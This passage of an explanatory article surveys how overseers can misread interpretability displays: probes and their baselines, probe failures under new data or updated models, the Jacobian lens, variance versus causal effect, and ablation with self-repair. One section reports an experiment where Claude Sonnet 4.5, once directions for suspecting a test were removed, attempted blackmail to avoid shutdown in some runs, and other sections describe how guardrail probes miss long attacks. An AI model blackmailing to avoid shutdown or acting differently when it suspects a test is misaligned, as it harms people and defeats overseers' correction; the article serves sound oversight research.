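| Othello square: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello square: own, opponent's or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
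| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age, gender, education or social status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | No clear gain |

The 0.97 for truth is strong evidence, because word patterns learned from number comparisons do no better than guessing on translations. A 0.97 for a user trait, the kind of score some dashboards show to users, would be weak evidence. The conversations were role-played to reveal the trait, so a simple word-based classifier did about as well as the probe. Garg concludes that the user-trait scores don't show whether the model represents these traits.

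In Othello, players flip each other's discs. The floor in the table is based on who placed each disc and ignores the flips, so a probe has to capture the flips to exceed it. The probe for the current player's own discs exceeded the floor, but the probe for black and white did not.

The results depend on the floor. With a floor that uses only the move number and the square's position, the black-and-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of −30%. A researcher who picked the floor after seeing the scores could therefore make the same probe look good or bad. Garg recommends choosing the floor beforehand and reporting several, from simple to rich.

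For the language models, the fixed ceiling of 1 can make a positive share too low, and a floor from a weak classifier can make it too high. When the floor and ceiling are close together, small changes in the raw score also move the share a lot. With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 0.97, a change of 0.01 in the raw score moves the share by 50 percentage points. The two endpoints therefore need to appear beside the share, as with min-max rescaling.

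### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model never learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. Hewitt and Liang recommended subtracting the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one.

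A probe that passes this test shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested this with amnesic probing, which removes the information that linear probes use to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech. They then checked whether the model got worse at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on that property.

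*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a similar comparison inside a larger model, using a probe for whether a statement is true and patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in activations. Removing patterns that matched the probe's direction but had little estimated effect on the output shifted the probe's reading by 0.24. Removing patterns that matched the direction and also had a large estimated effect shifted the reading by only 0.05 but flipped far more of the model's true-or-false answers. Someone watching only the probe would have wrongly concluded that the first removal had more effect on the model's answers.

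Miao and Ungar found two separate signals related to confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the activations predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. Another direction, almost perpendicular to the first, predicted how confident the model would claim to be. Steering along a direction for stated confidence changed the average claim on mathematics problems from 66% to 93%, or to 29% when the researchers reversed it. The model's stated confidence thus had a clear internal cause, but that cause was nearly unrelated to the signal that predicted accuracy. A display labeled "confidence" could show either the model's likely accuracy or the confidence it would claim.

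An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because it doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction being steered. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that read the truth perfectly from activations, yet small steering doses along the same direction had no consistent effect in two of the tests. The largest of these doses was only 8.6% of the activation's typical length. In one test, the model never told the truth to a rival even without steering, so the test could only have detected an increase in truth-telling.

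A positive result also needs a control, because any large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt the model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore compares its steering vector with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors change the output just as much, the effect is not specific to what the probe found.

Even a correct probe reading may not tell an overseer whether the model's final answer will be wrong. Goel and colleagues inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probe detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups, but among the problems with errors, its score barely predicted whether the final answer would be wrong. An overseer who stopped every run with an "error" score of 0.95 would interrupt some that would have ended correctly. When the researchers used the probe to trigger a recheck, rechecking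 made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones.

### New data and updated models

Developers test most probes on data similar to the training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. They scored each probe by how well it picked out unreliable answers, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is chance. The table gives results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets.

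| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on attention | Probability of the answer, no probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

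On familiar data, the two probes looked equally good, and both beat the probability that the model gave its own answer. On unfamiliar data, both did worse than that probability, and the attention probe sometimes did worse than chance. For long answers, the middle-layer probe's score dropped from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on unfamiliar data, though the answer's probability was useless for long answers even on familiar data. The drops were smaller when a language model judged which answers were correct.

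New probes trained on the unfamiliar data still worked well, so the information was still in the activations, but in a different direction from the one the old probes had learned. An overseer could not see this from the display, because the logistic function still produces scores between 0 and 1.

A probe can miss an attack just because the prompt is long. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* averages the scores of all tokens. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, which the logistic function converts to 0.99. With the same attack in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −1 and the screen shows 0.27.

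Scoring a text by its highest-scoring tokens instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because a long text has more chances to contain a high score by accident. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. The design Google's researchers selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long ordinary prompts.

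A probe might generalize better if it reads only the part of an activation that the model uses. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested this on models that judged whether programs were correct. The study used patching to find the part of the activation that controlled the verdict, then trained a probe on that part to predict whether the verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe beat the best ordinary method by 0.04 AUROC on average when the programming language changed. The advantage did not hold consistently for a second model or a different set of programming problems.

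The model can also change while the probe stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the earlier example with one harmful prompt in 1,000, that increase would reduce the share of true alarms from 9% to 0.7%, even if the probe still caught 99% of harmful prompts.

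AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in these comparisons, so a routine check of the ranking would have shown nothing wrong. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but many harmless prompts cross the threshold.

Developers can fix the false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting the threshold again. This worked in all nine comparisons where the researchers report the result, but it depends on the stored prompts being harmless. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% limit, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim included ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold rose so far that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

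## Activation size, explained variance and causal effect

Some displays of a model's internals show the length of an activation vector, how strongly a neuron fires, or what share of the variation in a set of activations a component explains. Later layers multiply the activation by their own weights, which amplify some directions and suppress others, so a component's effect on the output depends on those weights as well as on its size. People can therefore be wrong when they read a large share of the variation as a large influence on the output, which is an easy mistake to make.

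### How 6% of an activation can decide the output

Suppose an activation is the sum of two signals in perpendicular directions, one of size 1 and the other of size 4. Its squared length is 1² + 4² = 17. The small signal accounts for 1/17 of that, about 6%, and the large one accounts for the other 94%. Their shares of explained variance are the same if the two signals vary independently across inputs, with standard deviations of 1 and 4.

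The table shows three neurons that might read this activation. Each multiplies the two signals by its weights and adds the results.

| Weights on the small and large signal | Result | Small signal deleted | Large signal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 and 1 | 14 | 4 | 10 |

The neuron with weights 1 and 0 depends entirely on the small signal, so deleting the other 94% of the activation would not affect it. Even the neuron that uses both signals loses more when the small one disappears. A display showing "6%" and "94%" omits the weights, so an overseer could not predict any of these results from it.

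Layer normalization complicates the example because it rescales the whole activation before a layer reads it. Dividing by the length, √17 ≈ 4.1, shrinks the small signal from 1 to 0.24. If the large signal grew from 4 to 40, the small one would shrink to 0.025. A large component can therefore weaken all the others, even for neurons that give the large component no weight.

The shares also depend on the units. Researchers sometimes whiten activations, rescaling them so that every direction varies equally. In the example, dividing each signal by its typical size makes both sizes 1, so the small signal's share rises from 6% to 50% without any change to the model.

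### The Jacobian lens

The most detailed evidence that a small part of an activation can matter this much comes from Anthropic's Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. It replaces the layers between an activation and the output step with an estimate of their average effect, whereas the logit lens skips those layers.

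To get this estimate for a layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream would change each number in the final residual stream, at the same position and at later ones. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.03, the rate is 3. A table of such rates is a Jacobian matrix. They averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all positions t and t′ ≥ t

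lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, norm is the final layer normalization, and W_U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

The lens gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

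Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. To measure what share of an activation lies in the J-space, software searches for the combination closest to it. The researchers reported three such shares.

| What they split | Lens vectors allowed | Share of variance in the J-space |
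|---|---|---|
| Whole activations | About 25 | Never above 10%, after subtracting what random vectors explain |
| Vectors for named concepts | 16 | 6–7% (median) |
| Probes for unspoken steps in reasoning | 25 | Roughly 10–15% |

### Swapping the small part and the large part

To test whether this small share matters, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had computed a vector for each item by recording the activation just before the model answered a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. Then they swapped the chosen item for another, such as rugby, using only one of the two parts, and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

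They also tried swaps on 90 questions that require an unspoken step. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" should change the number of legs from 8 to 6. For these questions, they counted how often the new answer came first.

| What they swapped | Naming an item | Unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

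The last row is a control. Changing the remainder in one layer might cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, and so change the answer. The researchers blocked this route by clamping the activation's coordinates along the relevant lens vectors to their values from the unmodified run, at every position and layer. Clamping removed nearly all of the remainder's effect.

In the naming test, the researchers scaled all the edits to the same size, which makes the comparison fair per unit of length but changes the parts' natural proportions. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so a part with 6.5% of the variance has about 25% of the vector's length, and the remainder has about 97%. Scaling both to the same size therefore enlarges the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The result shows that the model is much more sensitive to a change in the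 J-space than to a change of the same size in the remainder, but the effects could differ at the parts' usual sizes.

The researchers chose lens vectors because they make the model say particular words, so the naming test is also partly circular. The questions with an unspoken step largely avoid this problem, since the swapped word is not the answer. The "spider" vector could still have contained some of the "8" vector. But swapping the unspoken concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model computed the concept first.

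The weights of later layers partly explain this. In the middle of the network, the next layer's block of neurons amplified lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. This resembles the neuron with weights 10 and 1, where the smaller signal had the larger effect.

The small J-space component doesn't control everything the model does. When researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in each task, so an overseer couldn't tell from its size or presence which outputs depended on it.

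The experiment most relevant to an overseer tested whether an email assistant would blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. After the researchers removed the lens directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This doesn't prove that an unspoken suspicion had prevented blackmail, because the edit also affected what the model wrote. It described the scenario as a test in 71% of runs before the edit and 3% after, and its written reasoning could have influenced what it did next.

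### What "less than a tenth" depends on

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's overall internal activity. That share depends on how many lens vectors the researchers allowed in each combination. The lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and together usually span all of it. Without limits on their number and sign, combinations of them could reproduce any activation exactly, and the share would be 100%.

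The limit is about 25 because, beyond that point, adding another lens vector typically improves the match no more than adding a random vector does. The number varies with the text, and the 10% excludes whatever the same number of random vectors would have explained.

A different method and scale can give a much larger share. Another tool in the same paper describes an activation with ten short phrases instead of single tokens. Its phrases explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's whitened activations, and because of the whitening this figure is not comparable with the 10%. A screen showing either number would also need to show which vectors were used, how many were allowed and the scale.

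The word list doesn't show how strongly each word is present. A word can rank first just because every other word is even weaker, and the heatmap in the researchers' interactive tool also shows ranks. Strength mattered in their experiments, where they swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in questions about each. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials overall, but the rate varied from 42 of 48 for countries to none of 48 for numbers. The swaps worked best where the original concept's lens vector had aligned closely with the activation, and number words had the weakest alignment. Displaying that alignment beside each word would let readers see when the lens has found only a faint match.

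One of the outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment replicated the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considered it useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behavior but less so for confirming them. Lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses. The reviewer expected these errors to matter more in interventions, where removing an inexact vector leaves part of the concept behind.

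Another replication, on two small GPT-2 models, failed. The logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in the other. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, and they wanted it to show intermediate steps instead, which makes this result less damaging. But in GPT-2 the Jacobian lens also did worse on the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to reconcile with a method designed to include later words. The replication did not try any swaps, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a comparable J-space.

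### Concepts in low-variance directions

Some displays plot each activation as a point along the two or three directions with the most variance. A concept that lies mostly in other directions would barely show up. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, looked for evidence of this in 17 open models, using 27 simple contrasts such as male versus female or present versus past tense.

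They ordered the directions in each model from highest to lowest variance, then added up each concept vector's squared length in that order. On average, the directions needed to reach half of a concept vector's squared length held 93% of the total variance, compared with 76% for random vectors. Concept vectors lay clearly further toward the low-variance end than random vectors in 14 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two small Llama models and OLMoE-1B-7B.

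The comparison with random vectors is essential because a random vector also leans toward low-variance directions. It spreads evenly over all directions, and most of them have low variance. The researchers report that, by another measure, concepts in all 17 models leaned toward low-variance directions. In the nine Qwen models for which they give the figures, random vectors did too, though less strongly.

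The variance in this study is computed from the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, not from activations. It measures how much the output vectors of different tokens differ along each direction. The study therefore doesn't show that concepts account for a small share of an activation, or that a map of activations would miss them.

The researchers then steered five models with either the high-variance or the low-variance part of each concept vector, and measured how much worse the models predicted ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 383% and 223%. A third model showed a similar difference at low strength, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. The researchers also chose which steering strengths to report after seeing the results. Disturbing high-variance directions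 may therefore be riskier in some models, but variance does not reliably predict the effect across all five.

### Gradient size and ablation

A gradient seems a more promising guide to causal effect than activation size, because it measures how sensitive the model's loss is to a change. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) tested this on small transformers, each with four layers and 20 components (16 attention heads and four blocks of neurons). Each model learned either to reverse or to sort a list of numbers. Ye ranked the components by the average size of the gradients for their weights, and separately by how much accuracy fell when each component's output was replaced with its average.

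The gradient and ablation rankings mostly agreed for reversal, with an average correlation of 0.72. For sorting, the correlation averaged only 0.27 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten models that differed only in their random starting point. Gradients in the sorting models were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last. Components in the last layer often ranked low by gradient but high by ablation. A gradient heatmap with one color scale for all layers would have made these components look unimportant.

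Second-layer heads showed the reverse pattern, but ablating them one at a time also gave a misleading result. In the sorting models, removing a single component that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, because other such components could partly replace it. Removing all of them together lowered accuracy by 43.8 points.

Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares it with the average loss from one component rather than the sum. About 3.5 attention heads per sorting model met Ye's criterion, so their individual losses would add up to around 11 points, and the joint loss was roughly four times that. The large gradients had pointed to a group of components that mattered together.

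These models are tiny and were tested on lists longer than those they were trained on. The gradients are taken with respect to the weights rather than the activations, so they measure how a small change to the weights would affect the loss, not what a component contributes to a particular output.

### Large values that carry little information

A large value can also mislead. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that are up to 100,000 times as large as typical ones. They occur at a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token and at certain punctuation marks, and stay nearly constant whatever the text is about. On a linear color scale that included the largest of them, typical values would look blank.

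Sun and colleagues found that setting a handful of massive activations to zero made the models' predictions collapse, while replacing them with their average over many texts changed almost nothing. The model needs these values to be large, partly because they help create attention sinks, but they contain almost no information about the current input. A display of activation size gives them nearly all the color, whereas a display of explained variance, measured at one position across many texts, would give them very little. To see what is unusual about an input, an overseer needs the second kind of display, or at least a color scale that subtracts each coordinate's average.

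The failed GPT-2 replication shows how such coordinates can distort an analysis. At one point, its author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrices, and these came from two coordinates known for massive activations. The lens then stopped responding to the prompts and produced only nine different top tokens across 60 of them, all filler such as commas and spaces. Its score still improved, and it seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, because common tokens are often a good guess for the next token.

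Connections between parts of a model can also be large but useless. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Multiplying one token's input vector by another token's output vector gives a weight that measures how much the first token directly raises the logit of the second. But 4,096 vectors cannot all be at right angles in 256 dimensions, so when training strengthens one useful connection, it changes others as a side effect. The researchers call irrelevant or harmful connections "interference weights".

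In one example, the model had to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest weight from "IN" was to "utions", a token that never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse, but it rarely had much effect because other parts of the model kept the probability of "utions" very low.

To separate size from effect, Turner and colleagues estimated how much removing each weight would change the output probabilities. If a weight adds a to the logit of one token, and that token has probability p, the estimate is

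effectiveness = average of ½ × a² × p × (1 − p)

A weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001% has an effectiveness of about 0.00002. A weight that adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.026, about 1,300 times as much. The factor p × (1 − p) is the slope of the softmax curve, which is nearly flat for very unlikely tokens.

Among the weights from "IN", the median size was about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness was one ten-thousandth of the largest. On a linear color scale, a typical connection would appear at about a third of full strength if colored by size, but would be invisible if colored by effectiveness. Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often than "E" does.

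Large weights can also cancel each other out. One pattern in the model responded to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. The direct input from position and the input through attention offset each other almost exactly, so their total stayed roughly constant. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would have concluded that the pattern tracked position.

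Size was sometimes a useful guide. For a pattern that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights made Chinese characters more likely and helped the model. Across the whole model, however, removing the least effective weights first did much less damage than removing the smallest first. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight helps or harms, so the researchers also measured how the loss changed when they removed individual weights. The most effective weights almost always helped, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

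### Features scaled to their own maximum

Another common display shows the features found by a sparse autoencoder. Each feature is a pattern in the model's activations, with a fixed vector and an activation that is zero on most tokens. A feature's page typically lists the texts where the feature was most active and shades each token by the feature's activation on that token divided by its highest recorded activation.

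When each feature is colored relative to its own maximum, as with saliency maps that each have their own scale, a feature that peaks at 50 and one that peaks at 0.5 both reach the darkest color. This makes it easy to see what each feature responds to, but not which one adds more to the residual stream. The original activations wouldn't show this either, because the size of a feature's contribution is its activation times the length of its vector. An activation of 50 with a vector of length 0.01 contributes as much as an activation of 0.5 with a vector of length 1. Some autoencoders give every vector the same length, which makes activations comparable across features but still doesn't show what later layers do with the contribution.

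A feature that activates strongly on a topic may be a poor tool for changing what the model says about it. The texts in such a display show only what activates a feature, though people often assume that the feature also makes the model write about the same thing. In 2025, Arad and colleagues scored features separately for how well they captured patterns in the input and how clearly they affected the output. Few features scored high on both, and steering worked two to three times as well after the researchers filtered out those with low output scores.

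Larger autoencoders find more features, but most of the additional ones may have little effect. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compares autoencoders of different sizes for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. It counts a feature as causal if its estimated effect on the output exceeds a threshold, set so that 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder pass.

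| | Smallest autoencoder | Largest autoencoder | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Features that fire on more than 1 in 10,000 tokens | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Features above the causal threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

A browser for the largest autoencoder could thus show nearly 250,000 active features, of which fewer than 1% passed the threshold for counting as causal. But the growth in causal features depends on the threshold. With a threshold one tenth as high, their number grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features. The result failed a robustness check that Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance, which required less than 10-fold growth at four of five thresholds, because growth stayed below that limit at only three. An appendix reports growth of 4.0-fold to 4.7-fold over an overlapping range of thresholds, which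 is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth that the main text gives for a threshold 0.3 times the original.

A feature's measured causal effect also depends on the intervention. Sarkar and Deka estimated effects from gradients. On a sample of 1,000 features, these estimates correlated at 0.84 with the effects of actual patching, but at only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero and 0.19 with the effects of setting them to their average.

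The researchers used these counts to estimate a layer's causal dimensionality, the effective number of directions in which a change affects the output. The definition starts from how strongly the output responds to small changes in each direction, averaged over many inputs. It converts these strengths, measured as squares, into shares s₁, s₂ and so on that add up to one, and computes

causal dimensionality = exp(−(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …))

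Two directions with shares of 50% each give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. For the Gemma layer, the estimate was about 1,990 out of a possible 2,304, which would mean that almost every direction matters for some text. But the 95% interval is wide, running from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is more than twice the number of dimensions. A different summary, based on how evenly the effects are spread over features, gave about 280.

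Sarkar and Deka report exactly 328 causal features in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a model three and a half times as large. They acknowledge that the match is automatic, because they normalized the threshold by setting it at the top 2% of each model's 16,384 features. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one gave 336 features, which is better evidence that the two models are similar.

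The same procedure selected the top 2% of features as causal at each of eight depths in Gemma-2-2B, giving 328 per layer, although the score needed to qualify was 20 times as high in layer 1 as in layer 23. If a tool highlighted the top 2% in every layer, all the layers would look equally active. If it applied layer 1's threshold to every layer, it would highlight few features in layer 23. A reader could tell these cases apart only if the screen showed each layer's threshold in the original unit.

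## How interventions can mislead too

When a display leaves doubt about whether a component matters, an overseer can remove it and see what happens. The result is more direct evidence than a color or a percentage, but it can also mislead, because later layers rescale whatever the edit leaves behind and the edit can put the model in a state that no text would produce.

### What layer normalization does to an edit

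Layer normalization, the rescaling step before each layer and before the output step, turns an activation x into

LN(x) = γ × (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β

Here m is the average of the numbers in x, v is their variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns γ and β separately for each coordinate. Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a simpler version that leaves out m and β and divides by the root mean square. In both versions the divisor depends on every number in x.

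Suppose an activation has two parts, (3, 4), and a step rescales it to length 1. Its length is 5, so the next layer receives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the second part before this step leaves (3, 0), which has length 3 and becomes (1, 0). The first part the next layer receives has grown from 0.6 to 1, although the intervention removed only the second part.

Now suppose the logit for "approve" is the sum of the two rescaled parts. Ablating the second part lowers the logit from 1.4 to 1, so that part seems to have contributed 0.4, but it had been supplying 0.8. If the researcher had kept the divisor at 5, the logit would have fallen to 0.6, showing the full drop of 0.8.

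Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula for an ablation that no later layer responds to:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and the direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logit. The numbers above give (5/3 − 1) × 1.4 − (5/3) × 0.8 = −0.4. Even a small change in the divisor can matter when the logit is large. If S/S′ is 1.02 and the logit is 15, the first term adds 0.3, which offsets more than half of the loss from removing a component that contributed 0.5.

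### How later layers make up for a loss

Components after the edit can also change their output in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the top answer's logit with its total effect, which is how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because the replacement can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

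When a middle layer was ablated, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 2 logits would lower the total by only 0.6. Part of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and part came from late blocks of neurons that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that such repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model, but this model was trained without it.

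Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. In several model families, later components partly made up for the missing head, an effect called self-repair, but they did so erratically. They might replace most of the head's contribution on one token and little on another, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Normalization alone offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where the head contributed most. Rushing and Nanda also write that normalization explains at most roughly 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They take the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. They suggest that the divisor shrinks because a head with a large effect tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing its output shortens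 the whole vector.

Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so researchers can usually find them even when every score is too low. The risk is greater for an overseer who takes a small ablation score as proof that a component is harmless.

More recent work suggests that layers also counteract each other when nobody has edited anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write in seven families of open models. In five of them, a layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Phi.

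Patrawala and colleagues then changed the size of one layer's contribution before the next layer received it. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often replaced it with something similar, especially early in the model, though they caution that this replacement may be a separate mechanism. Among the strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

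A display and an ablation can therefore disagree without either being wrong. If a head adds 1 logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, a display of direct effects shows the head's own contribution of 1, while ablating the head lowers the output by its net effect of 0.3.

### Neurons that act through the divisor

Because of normalization, a component can also have a large effect when removed even if it adds nothing to any logit. Suppose the logit difference between two answers is 5 times the first part of the rescaled activation and doesn't depend on the second part. If the activation is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the difference is 5 × 0.6 = 3 and the top answer gets a probability of 95%. Removing the component that wrote the 4 raises the difference to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. That component had made the other answer seven times as likely only by making the activation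 longer.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons that work this way in the last layer of models from several families, with up to 7 billion parameters. The neurons are called entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out the output probabilities are. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the output step almost ignores about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions.

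One experiment isolated the role of normalization by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once with the normalization divisor free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was nearly the same in both cases. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much larger when the divisor could change.

In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 the same 100 tokens twice in a row. The model became much more confident during the repeat. When they capped one entropy neuron at its average from the first pass, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

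Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the divisor as one way to avoid accidental self-repair, but this would hide most of an entropy neuron's effect. Running the ablation with the divisor both frozen and unfrozen, as Stolfo and colleagues did, shows how much of the result depends on normalization.

Some ways of scoring the output would also miss these neurons. They rarely change which token ranks first, so counting changed answers would detect little of their effect. An entropy neuron slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and lowers it on confident mistakes, so its effects can cancel in an average. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by averaging the absolute changes in loss.

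### When another component does the same job

Removing a component may change little because another one carries the same information. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested for such redundancy in a model they had trained with four parallel residual streams instead of the usual one. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage disappeared:

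recovery = 1 − (KL divergence with one stream restored) / (KL divergence with both removed)

KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the intact model's. Restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair.

Restoring one stream of a pair leaves only the other removed, so these figures also show the effect of ablating a single stream. For streams 0 and 2, removing stream 0 alone did about 25% as much damage as removing both, and removing stream 2 alone did about 19%. Together, that is less than half of the joint damage. Few models have several residual streams, so the percentages may not apply to other models, but the small sorting models described earlier showed the same pattern with ordinary attention heads.

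### What to put in a component's place

As with massive activations, the result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the original value. Suppose a component's output is always between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, and is 11 on the current input. Setting it to zero removes 11 units, while setting it to the average removes 1. Using zero tests whether the model depends on the component at all, while using the average tests whether it depends on the component's information about this input. Swapping in the output from another text is a different test, because it can insert information that is wrong for the current input.

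The replacement also affects normalization. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the small model Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

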